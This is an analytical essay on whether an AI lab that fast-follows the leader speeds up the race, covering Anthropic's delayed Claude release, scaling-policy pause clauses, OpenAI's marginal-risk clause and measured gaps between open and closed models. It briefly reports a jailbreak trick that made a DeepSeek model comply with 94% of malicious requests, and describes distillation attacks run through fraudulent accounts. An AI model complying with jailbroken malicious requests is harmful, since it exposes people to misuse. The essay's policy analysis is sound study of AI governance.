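# Does fast-following a leading AI lab intensify the race?

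## What fast-following is and why some labs saw it as restraint

Fast-following is a business strategy in which a company lets a rival release a new kind of product, then quickly matches it. Some people in and around the labs that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models came to see it as a form of restraint. They reasoned that a lab that only matched what its rivals had already released could stay close enough to do useful AI safety research without giving anyone a reason to hurry. The best-known case is Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which had a working chatbot in 2022 but didn't release it until a competitor had released one.

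Doubters think such a lab may still speed up the field, because a leader with a rival close behind has less room to slow down, even if the rival never tries to take the lead. Part of the disagreement comes from people using a few words loosely.

### Frontier, leader and lead

The *frontier* is the highest level of AI capability that any lab has reached so far. The released frontier counts only models that people outside the lab can use, while the internal frontier includes models that a lab keeps to itself. The gap between them became visible in April 2026, when Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not intend to offer to the public. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication on AI governance, reports that Anthropic judged the model's hacking skills too advanced for broad release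 and gave access only to selected technology partners. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, according to a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported in Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). Anyone who judged the frontier by public models during those months would have placed it too low.

The *leader* is the lab with the most capable models at a given time. Its *lead*, or margin, is the time the nearest rival would need to reach the leader's current capability. Months are a more useful unit here than test scores because they can be compared directly with how long a lab pauses for safety work. A *fast follower* is a lab that matches the leader's released capabilities within months and does not try to exceed them.

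Release dates don't always show how far apart two labs are, or which one is ahead. Suppose Lab A finishes a model in September, tests it, and releases it in January. Lab B finishes an equally strong model in April and releases it at once. Customers see B three months behind, but B finished seven months after A. If B had instead finished in August and held its model until February, customers would still take B for the follower, even though it finished a month before A. Something close to the second case happened in 2022.

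Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

A lab is *racing* if it develops AI faster, or with less safety work, than it would if no rival could overtake it. A lab that moves fast because its managers believe AI will cure diseases isn't racing if it would do the same without competitors. Even a slow lab may be racing if it would otherwise have moved more slowly.

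### What "intensifying the race" can mean

The claim that a follower intensifies the race could mean three different things. Capabilities might improve faster, so that the leader's next big model arrives after six months, say, instead of nine. Safety might get a smaller share of the effort. For example, if a lab with 500 researchers, 100 of them working on safety, responds to a rival by hiring 500 more people to work on capabilities, safety's share drops from 20% to 10% even though nobody has stopped doing safety research. Or more money and computer chips might enter the field, because investors and suppliers who see a close contest become willing to back more labs.

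These effects can occur separately. A lab under pressure might cut its safety testing short to release a finished model sooner, which lowers the safety share without advancing the internal frontier. New money might go into serving customers without speeding up research. Capabilities could also speed up while the safety share holds steady, which would still do some harm because some safety work takes time that extra staff cannot shorten. So we can infer little about whether anyone skimped on safety just from the fact that a follower drew in investment, for instance.

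All three claims also need a comparison with what would have happened without the follower, which is hard to establish. If Lab A speeds up after Lab B catches it, B may be the cause, but A might have sped up anyway because chips got cheaper or because Lab C was also closing in. "Without the follower" can also describe several different worlds. B might never have existed, in which case its researchers would have worked somewhere else, perhaps for A. B might have existed but stayed a year behind, or built the same models and shown them to nobody. For a lab deciding how to behave, the useful comparison is with a world in which it stays back and the others do not. A lab judged by that comparison is an *additional follower*, and its effect could be large or close to nothing, depending on which other labs are near the front.

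### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Amodei was vice president of research at OpenAI until late 2020, when he left with several colleagues to found Anthropic and promised to put safety first. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), which carried a Reuters investigation, reports that OpenAI hurried the launch because of rumours about Anthropic's project. Anthropic released Claude a few months later.

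Anthropic explained its reasoning in *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023. It argued that safety researchers need large models because some of the gravest problems might arise only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how the methods hold up as models grow, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models will produce convincing evidence of it. By this argument, a safety-minded lab could not stay far behind the frontier. But building such models might also speed up the release of dangerous technology. Anthropic wrote that it had to make "every effort" to avoid that, and described the result as a balancing act.

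Holding Claude back was one way to strike the balance. Anthropic said that it generally did not publish its capabilities research, because it did not want to speed up progress, and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier abilities even without publishing. It had decided to use the first Claude for safety research rather than public products, and began deploying it once "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had become smaller. The wording suggests that a gap remained, and at least one reader at the time took it to mean that Claude was still somewhat ahead of anything the public could use. On that reading, Anthropic was never quite a follower in 2023 and had waited until its release would no longer be a shock.

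The argument for seeing fast-following as restraint starts with what happens when a lab releases something clearly better than existing products. The release shows every competitor what is possible and gives their investors and customers a reason to demand the same. Matching a product already on sale does little or none of this. The argument assumes that novelty makes rivals hurry. If they hurry because a competitor is near, matching is no safer than leading by a small amount.

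Amodei gave his account of the episode in a February 2026 podcast interview with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). He said Anthropic did not release the model because it worried about starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. He called the situation a "one-time overhang" because a few companies could see how powerful the models were and the public could not. Once another company released its chatbot, he said, the race had begun and Anthropic felt free to join. He estimated that "the world probably gained a few months" and that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI by waiting.

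That estimate depends on the comparison. Compared with launching Claude as soon as it was trained, waiting gained at most the roughly seven months from the spring of 2022 to the end of November, and probably less, since turning a model into a product takes time. But building Claude and holding it back may have sped up the race compared with never building it, because the reported rumours suggest that it hurried a rival even though nobody outside Anthropic could use it. Amodei's figure is plausible for the first comparison, though he had an interest in it, since he raised the episode as proof that the company means what it says about safety.

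### The delay as a costly signal

The episode became widely known through a policy paper. In October 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, or CSET, published *Decoding Intentions* by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. Their subject was how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable. Anyone can claim to be careful, so they looked at costly signals, which are statements or actions for which the sender pays a price, in money, reputation or politics, if they back down or fail to deliver. They distinguished four kinds:

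- tying hands, through public commitments that are embarrassing to break;
- sunk costs, priced in from the start, such as investment in testing facilities;
- installment costs, which the sender goes on paying in the future, such as lasting verification arrangements;
- reducible costs, paid up front but possible to offset over time, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret.

In a case study of private companies, the three authors compared Anthropic's delay with the system card that OpenAI published for GPT-4. They classed the delay as an installment cost. They argued that by waiting until another company had released a similarly capable product, Anthropic gave up future revenue and showed that it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off. They thought Anthropic did this to build industry norms, not to win market share later.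 Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and the comparison reportedly angered the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The board fired him the following month, but he returned within days, and Toner left the board.

Anthropic's decision to let ChatGPT go first seems to have been costly. Reuters found that the company needed about three years to catch up with OpenAI, which fits Amodei's remark about the consumer market. The decision was not fatal, though. By the time of the company's stock-market listing in November 2026, Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, could describe it as worth $1.5 trillion, and the founders had told investors that they were prepared to make the same decision again. The decision is weaker as a signal of future restraint. Waiting in 2022 showed that Anthropic would give up revenue in that situation, but it did not bind the company to wait the next time, and a costly signal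 in the authors' sense needs some penalty for backing down.

### Claude 3 and the argument over a promise

Many people believed Anthropic had a binding rule against advancing the frontier with its public releases. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, understood from Amodei that the company had made a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The essayist Gwern Branwen came away from a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022 with much the same understanding. Anthropic would invest heavily and build models at or beyond the frontier for its own research, but it would release only second-best models to the public until someone else released something better. Claude 1 and Claude 2 seemed to fit this policy, since Claude 2 was clearly weaker than GPT-4.

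In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said that the largest version, Opus, outperformed its peers on most of the common benchmarks and led the field in general intelligence. People who had believed in the rule saw this as a broken promise. They pointed out that several people had come away from separate private conversations with the same belief, that some had invested money or considered jobs partly because of it, and that Anthropic had let the belief stand while it was useful. They said that if the strategy had changed because the world had changed, the company should have announced it.

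Others remembered no promise. A researcher who joined Anthropic said that when he was trying to work out its strategy from outside, he never got the impression that it would refuse to advance the state of the art. He thought the company meant to think carefully about when to release things. Some employees said staying behind had been a priority at the time but never a policy. On this view, the commitments that counted were those in the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which tied building stronger models to safety measures and did not mention rivals' releases. Defenders also noted that much depended on the word "meaningfully", and some doubted that Claude 3 had moved the frontier by much.

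The critics rely on recollections of private talks, which cannot establish Amodei's exact words but are fairly strong evidence of what his listeners took away. The written record from March 2023 describes a balancing act rather than a rule, which favours the view that he was stating an intention. The likeliest explanation is therefore that Amodei described a plan and several people heard a pledge, though this does not settle whether anyone at Anthropic noticed the misunderstanding and left it alone. Some of the sharpest critics complained about trust and did not argue that the release had made the world more dangerous. In an informal poll of readers of the forum where much of the argument took place, most did not think it had.

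The distinction still matters to the race because a rival can rely on a pledge to follow more than on a plan to follow. If OpenAI's managers had been certain that Anthropic would never release a model better than OpenAI's best, they could have stopped treating it as a threat to their lead, though they would still have had to compete with it for customers. A policy of following only until the follower can lead does not give them that assurance.

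Anthropic did become able to lead, and although it was not always first, it stopped waiting for other labs to go first. The Reuters investigation dates the change to late 2025, when a strong update to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, led OpenAI to move resources into its own coding product. Amodei told Kamath that the goal is "to stay on the frontier of the technology" while working on safety. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), described the company's course as a middle way of building carefully, succeeding commercially, and getting labs to compete on safety. He calls this a *race to the top*. The same essay called for *pacing*, a deliberate slowing of capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Within weeks, Anthropic was weighing the release of a new model to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic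 considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026).

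## The argument that a close follower takes away the leader's time to slow down

Critics of fast-following think labs hurry when a rival is close enough to overtake them, whether or not it has shown them anything new. In steps, their argument goes like this:

1. A follower that matches the leader's released models shrinks the lead that matters to the leader.
2. A leader can delay for safety only about as long as its lead lasts.
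3. The leader would spend some of its lead on safety.
4. Without this follower, the lead would have stayed larger.

The conclusion is that the follower makes the leader less cautious without ever passing it.

This can happen without anyone breaking a promise. The follower may sincerely intend never to lead, and the leader may sincerely care about safety, but the leader will still do less safety work than it would have done with a larger lead. Some of the argument is arithmetic, and the rest depends on facts about particular labs, such as what the leader believes about its rivals, what it would do with extra months, and who else would be close behind without this follower.

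### A leader six months ahead

Suppose Lab A's best model is six months ahead of anyone else's. If A spends four months on extra safety work and makes no capability gains in that time, it still has a two-month lead when it resumes capability work. Now suppose Lab B is only two months behind A. If A does the same safety work, B catches up after two months and is two months ahead by the time A finishes. To stay first, A would have to stop the safety work halfway through. B's presence has cut the longest pause A can take without losing its lead from six months to two.

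Slowing down costs a lead in the same way as stopping. A lab that runs at half speed loses half a month of lead every month, so a six-month lead pays for a year at half speed and a two-month lead pays for four months. (All this assumes that the labs otherwise move at the same speed.)

In the example, though, B ends up in front only because it keeps going after it draws level with A, which a fast follower by definition does not try to do. If B stopped at A's level and waited, A could pause for the full four months, or even six, and still be joint first, because every other rival started six months behind. A would lose money, because customers could buy an equally good model from B.

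So the argument needs A to doubt that B will stop at A's level, which is reasonable. Several people had expected Anthropic to stay behind its rivals, until it released Claude 3. A leader that planned its safety work around a rival's stated intention to follow would be taking a large risk, because the rival could quickly change its mind. B's ability to pass A therefore shortens A's pause, whatever B intends, and B can undo this effect only as far as it can convince A that it will hold back. This is a narrower claim than "matching is as bad as leading", and I think only the narrower claim holds up. It would largely not apply to a follower with a binding, checkable commitment to stop at the leader's level.

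### When the leader keeps a stronger model inside

The example also assumed that everyone could see A's best model. Suppose instead that A sells one model and keeps a stronger one for internal use, four months of work ahead of the one on sale. B is two months from matching the model on sale, so at A's pace it needs six months to match the internal one. A can do the same four months of safety work it would do if B weren't there and still be two months ahead.

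On these numbers, matching released models has not reduced A's lead at the internal frontier, but it has changed A's sales. After two months, customers can get an equally good model from B while A has a better one it hasn't released. A's managers will feel pressure to release it, and they might cut short the testing that comes first. A hurried release matters more than a shorter pause in development if the main worry is criminals using a public model to attack computer networks. It matters less if the worry is a model that its own developers cannot control, since that model may be dangerous before anyone sells it.

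How B catches up also matters. In *2028* (2026), a policy essay on competition with China, Anthropic complains of "distillation attacks", in which a lab opens thousands of fraudulent accounts on a rival's service, collects the model's answers and uses them to reproduce its abilities. A lab that depended on this method could not copy an unreleased model, so the leader could protect its lead by withholding new models. But a lab that reached the same level with its own research and chips could keep advancing past it. If both kinds of follower released equally good products, the leader could not tell from the products alone which kind it was facing.

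B may also have a stronger model that it hasn't released. A then has to guess how far ahead it is, and its behaviour depends on that guess. A cautious manager at A who can't rule out that B has caught up will act as if it has. The claim that matching shrinks the lead is therefore partly about what A knows of B's progress. A follower could soften the effect by showing rivals how far behind it is, although I know of no lab that has offered to do so.

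### The limit in Anthropic's policy

Critics say AI labs can delay only while they lead, and Anthropic has now put that idea in writing.

From September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with an appendix on what Anthropic will do in particular competitive situations. One of these, headed "Anthropic in the lead" (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), applies if Anthropic has developed or is about to develop a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed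 to get one, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

That is nearly the critics' second premise in the company's own words. But the threshold is high. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could do all the work of a large, elite research group, or speed that work up enormously, in fields where rapid progress might endanger international security or upset the balance of power. For now it tests this only on AI research, by asking whether the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Below that level the clause requires no delay, no matter how long the lead is. Anthropic also did not put a number on "significant".

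In Lab A's case, the clause makes a close follower matter more than the arithmetic alone would. If every rival were six months behind, A would be committed to a delay that might last for most of those six months. If B were two months behind, A could hardly claim clear evidence that no competitor would "soon" have such a model. The clause would then not apply, and A's promised delay would fall from several months to none. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

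A second clause can have the opposite effect. If Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* competitors with highly capable models, or close to having them, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, it commits to match or exceed their protection and to delay until it can. A close follower with excellent safeguards can therefore leave Anthropic with a duty to delay, but only if every other lab near the front is careful too, which the follower can't control. A third clause commits Anthropic to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar or lower cost, but doesn't require it to delay to do so.

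The clause on leading was unchanged in July, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reached version 3.4. By then the company had added that it might take precautions in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in cases the clauses did not cover. These additions don't commit it to doing either.

### Why Anthropic dropped the earlier pledge

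Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. Everyone would be better off if all labs were careful, but a lab that is careful alone bears the burden and gets little of the benefit, because the danger to society depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argued that if one lab paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible labs would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

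Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller, three-part account in its announcement of the new version. First, tests of dangerous abilities had proved ambiguous, so the company could often show neither that a model was safe nor that it was dangerous. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the strongest safeguards in the old policy might be impossible for one company to achieve. The company's example was a security standard that RAND, an American research organisation, drew up to stop the world's most capable hackers. RAND described the standard as "currently not possible" and thought meeting it would probably require help from the national security community.

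Only some of this concerns rivals. A lab with a two-year lead would still have ambiguous tests and would still need the government's help to keep out the best foreign spies. So the February change is good evidence that Anthropic accepts the premise about leads, but weaker evidence that close rivals made the old pledge unworkable.

The old pledge was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote served as an escape clause, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research group GovAI. In the 2023 version, the footnote covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to act. Williams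 and Freund say that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not follow, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

They were uneasy at first, mainly because they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They later viewed it more favourably, partly because they had always doubted that the company would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a commitment it would not keep. I find the point about honesty persuasive. Their doubt is less reassuring about the argument over followers, since it suggests that the length of the lead may never have decided whether the company would pause.

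Semafor reported in February that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no one company could slow down without regulation. The person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy argued that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

The rule suits the people making these statements. It is easy to say "We would slow down if we were further ahead" while nobody is far ahead, and a lab that wanted to keep going anyway would say the same. The clause at least makes the promise public, so outsiders could hold Anthropic to it if it did gain a long lead.

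### OpenAI's clause on rivals without safeguards

People often mention an OpenAI provision alongside Anthropic's, but it works differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model at the "High" level, which might for example help a novice make a known biological weapon, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, so it committed to halting further development of such a model until it had.

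Under the heading "Marginal risk", OpenAI says that if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area. It sets three conditions. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, and it must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", with evidence to support that.

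The length of OpenAI's lead doesn't matter here. Suppose OpenAI reaches the High level in January with full safeguards, and a rival reaches it in March with hardly any. From March, OpenAI may relax its protections even though it is in no danger of losing its lead. The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm when people can get similar capabilities from a rival that has few. If the rival had comparable safeguards, its arrival would not change what OpenAI may do.

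So OpenAI's clause supports the critics' conclusion, but for a reason their premises leave out. Even without passing the leader or shortening any pause, a follower can weaken the leader's precautions by making them seem less useful, though only if the follower is careless. The condition that OpenAI must stay more protective than its rival also prevents, at least as written, a cycle in which each lab loosens its safeguards in response to the other. If the rival had adopted the same rule, it could not use OpenAI's relaxed safeguards as a reason to cut its own, because OpenAI's would still be better.

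Safeguards take months to build, so a lab that requires fewer of them can release sooner. Because the clause covers the Critical level, a careless rival might give OpenAI grounds to soften even the requirement that would otherwise have halted development. OpenAI has not said whether it reads the clause that way. Its announcement mentions only a rival that "releases a high-risk system", which is easier to confirm than what a rival has built in private.

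### What "can" means

"A leader can delay only as long as its lead lasts" is ambiguous, because a lab can stop whenever it likes. The claim could mean that the leader's managers will not accept being second, or that delay is no longer useful once the lead is gone. If the danger is a *shared hazard*, a risk of catastrophe that any one lab's development creates and everybody bears, then a leader that waits after others have passed it no longer protects anyone from the dangerous model, because somebody else has built it.

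On the first reading, the premise depends on the people in charge, so a new chief executive or a frightened board could change it. Anthropic mostly relies on the second reading. But a pause can still be useful after a rival catches up. A lab that has paused can publish what it has learned, and one more careful lab means one less source of accidents. A pause might also alarm governments into acting. Williams and Freund argue similarly that pausing under the old policy would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious.

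The case for fast-following rests on the claim that a lab a few months behind the leader can do good safety research and stay in business. If so, a leader that pauses for too long becomes a fast follower, two months behind, in the position the strategy recommends. Defenders of fast-following therefore cannot easily argue that a safety-minded leader must never risk falling into second place.

How much a leader risks by pausing depends on who overtakes it. A careful leader loses money and little else if the new leader is also careful, but if the new leader cuts corners, the pause has put a less careful lab at the frontier. This is what Anthropic means by the weakest protections setting the pace, and it makes the premise stronger when the follower is less careful. A leader has less to fear from a long pause with a trustworthy lab two months behind it than with a reckless lab four months behind.

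### Narrow leads between countries

Anthropic has argued that close competition is dangerous, though it was writing about nations rather than labs. In its *2028* essay, published on 14 May 2026, Anthropic imagined two futures. In one, the United States tightens its controls on exports of AI chips and stops Chinese labs from copying American models, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese labs are only a few months behind. Anthropic wanted to avoid what it called "a destabilizing neck-and-neck race".

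Two of Anthropic's reasons concern safety. If Chinese labs are close behind or level, private firms in both countries are "likely to feel more pressure to release new models and products faster", without prudent testing first. Governments might also hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A long lead would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set the rules. Anthropic also thought a large advantage would make talks with China about AI safety more productive.

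The critics' argument is the statement about firms applied to American rivals. If a Chinese lab three months behind makes an American company skimp on testing, an American lab three months behind probably would too. The pressure should, if anything, be greater, since a bank in Chicago that would never buy a Chinese model can easily switch between American suppliers. A company's lead is only as long as the gap to its nearest rival, so even if every Chinese lab were 18 months back, an American company with a domestic competitor two months behind would have a lead of only two months. In Anthropic's preferred future, a small number of American labs share the frontier, which would give the country more time to slow down but wouldn't necessarily give any company more.

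Competition between American companies differs from competition between the US and China because Congress can make the companies slow down at the same time, while no authority can do that to both countries. So the fear that a government will put off regulating because of a rival has no close counterpart between companies in one country. If Chinese labs really were 18 months behind, Congress could require a year of extra testing from every American lab without losing the national lead. A long lead between countries might therefore help solve the problem between companies, if Congress used it this way.

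Anthropic also had reasons for wanting the national lead that don't apply well to one American lab closely following another. Most of the essay is about the danger that an authoritarian government with the best AI would use it for surveillance, censorship and war. That is much less of a worry when both labs are American. Anthropic also described Chinese labs as less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year. In a government test, one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese labs often release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so users can remove any safeguards. Such a follower is dangerous regardless of any pressure it puts on the leader.

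Anthropic offered no measurements of the pressure on firms. It wrote only that a close race "could" make safety efforts harder, and it has a commercial interest in controls that hold back Chinese competitors. Still, because it has said that narrow leads push labs into hasty releases, it can't easily answer its critics by saying that narrow leads don't matter. It can still argue that a careful domestic follower adds less pressure than a careless foreign one, or that such a follower brings benefits that outweigh the pressure.

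### What else a leader could do with its lead

I expect most sceptics to question the premise that the leader would spend some of its lead on safety, since a company could use that time in other ways.

The leader might use its lead to make more profit. A lab with the only model of its kind can charge more for it and put off the expensive work of replacing it. The frontier would then move more slowly, but the lab would not be doing any more safety work. A follower that ended this period would speed up capabilities without reducing caution. Critics could still fairly say that the follower intensified the race, but the harm would be faster capabilities progress rather than lost time for safety work.

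The leader might instead use its lead to go faster. The *2028* essay treats the American lead as both breathing room and an advantage that compounds. More chips allow more experiments, which produce better methods, and leading models increasingly help to build their successors. In the essay's favourable future, the lead is "growing", a stronger position attracts allies and talent that strengthen it further, and nobody spends the 12 to 24 months on a pause. If a lead works like this, each month of delay sets the leader back by more than a month, because it also loses the growth that month would have brought. A leader may therefore be most reluctant to stop when it is furthest ahead.

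How much this weakens the argument depends on what share of its lead the leader would spend on extra safety work. If the share is a tenth, the leader would spend about 18 days with a six-month lead, but only about 6 with a follower two months behind, a loss of 12 days. If the share is half, the loss is two months.

A leader might also plan a fixed amount of safety work, in which case a close follower may not reduce it. If A wants three more weeks of testing and B is two months behind, A can do the testing and still release well before B. The critics' four premises can all be true in this case and their conclusion still false. They also need the premise, usually left unstated, that the leader would want a longer delay than its lead allows. That seems doubtful for routine testing before a release. It is much more plausible for the case Anthropic's clause addresses, a model able to speed up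 AI research dramatically, because nobody can yet say how long it would take to make a convincing safety argument for one. The critics' argument therefore probably gets stronger as models become more dangerous.

Critics of fast-following have little evidence so far that leading labs have used their leads to slow down.

### One follower among several

The last premise compares the actual world with one in which B stayed back, so B's effect depends on who else is near the front. Suppose B is two months behind A. If the next rival is six months behind A, B shortens A's lead by four months. If another lab, C, is three months behind A, B shortens the lead by only one month. If C is also two months behind, B has no effect, because A's lead would be the same without it.

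If American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei has remarked, a follower could reasonably conclude that its own withdrawal would usually change little. B and C may each be right that leaving alone would give A nothing, but if both left, A would get back the four months, so the small effect of each withdrawal doesn't excuse them as a pair. Still, a lab deciding by itself whether to stay near the frontier can have almost no effect on the leader's room to slow down, even when the followers together have taken most of it.

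## What one more follower changes: the gap, the investment and the chips

Another follower shortens the leader's lead only if it becomes the nearest rival. Suppose Lab B is two months behind Lab A. If a new lab, C, stays three months behind A, the lead is still two months, but if C gets to one month behind, the lead halves.

A usually has to guess at those gaps, though, so a new lab can matter even when it is no better than the others. Suppose A knows only that each rival is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to six months behind, and that the rivals progress independently. A's expected lead over the nearest of n rivals is then 6/(n + 1) months, which is three months with one rival, two with two, one and a half with three, and 1.2 with four. The second rival therefore shortens A's expected lead by a month, and the fourth shortens it by about nine days. Real labs read the same papers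 and buy the same chips, so their progress is not independent, and later arrivals probably matter even less than this.

### How far behind the followers are

Near the end of November 2026, the two leading labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, had the same model score, 174, in a measure-by-measure comparison in the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The lead between them on released models was close to zero, and no third lab could have shortened it.

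Most published estimates of the gap in months instead compare the best open-weight model with the best closed model, one that people can use only through a company's service. Chinese labs make most of the strong open-weight models, so these estimates roughly show how far the next group of labs trails the leading pair, although Google or Meta may be closer.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest measurements of the gap. It counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first had an equal or better score to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and its gap had grown to 93 days only because 29 days had passed. The best American open-weight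 model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. At their releases, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

A follower's gap therefore grows by a day every day and drops when the follower releases a new model. Another follower can also reduce the leader's average margin by releasing at different times. Suppose Lab B releases every two months, and its gap is two months just after a release and four just before the next, so the leader's average margin is three months. If an equally good Lab C also releases every two months, but midway between Lab B's releases, the closer lab is never more than three months behind, and the average margin falls to two and a half.

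Trend lines are a poor guide to where the gap is going. In June, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended the trend on one popular index to the date when the gap would reach zero, but also found that the average gap over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat near five months. On that date, the gap was three months by Raschka's count.

### Why the estimates disagree

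Estimates of the gap for a single model can differ by several months. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) put it about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and about five months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight in the first index. For the second, the research group Epoch AI estimates how capable a model must be to score 50% on each benchmark, and how sharply scores rise with capability. It then finds the capability score that best fits all of a model's results, so a good result on an easy test counts for less. Kimi K3 was close to the best American models at coding, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

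Developers can also train on tasks that resemble a public test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the ones with private questions. The private figure may be too high, because OpenAI has seen most of the FrontierMath problems and the outside companies that run open models for private tests sometimes run them badly. Still, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

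The gap looks even wider on dangerous skills. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American government test of hacking ability, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that by October the best open-weight model at such tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had reached the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier. A leader worried about what criminals could do with its next model should care more about this gap than about the three-month gap on a general index.

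Some of the disagreement comes from how the gap between open and closed models is measured. Between January and May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months, counting an open model as caught up once it was no longer clearly worse than an older closed one. Requiring it to score strictly higher raised the figure to six months. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, or about seven months of progress at Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that models can complete and gives a lag of about 4.4 months, during which the tasks closed models can handle become 1.74 times as long.

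All of these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The lead that limits a pause is the forward gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, and it can be longer if the leader has recently made a large jump. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* forecast that Moonshot would match it around 23 December. That is a forward gap of 8.6 months, with a range of roughly 7 to 10.6, while Moonshot was about five months behind by the backward measure. By 4 November Moonshot had a model that scored higher, on a different index, than Claude Fable 5, which is roughly equal to Mythos Preview. So the forward gap was real, but Moonshot closed it near the fast end of the forecast range.

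None of these counts includes models that a lab has finished but not released. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI completed GPT-4's training 218 days before releasing it. If closed labs hold their models back longer than open labs do, the gap between their best internal models is wider than any published figure.

### Catching up costs less than leading

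Cloutier and colleagues divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open models took to catch the first closed model of each. That time roughly halved with each era. In the reasoning era, which OpenAI's o1-preview opened in September 2024, it was 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the authors say they still prefer Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests. But the general pattern is clear enough, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) explains much of it.

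The easiest thing to copy is the knowledge that something works. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, which several runners broke soon after Roger Bannister showed in 1954 that it was possible. OpenAI said little about how it built o1. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that the release alone showed that reasoning models could be scaled up, and that competitors then shifted their effort to a goal they knew was achievable. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1. Epoch estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

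Published hints help too. Working from limited public information, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Researchers also gossip and take what they know to new employers.

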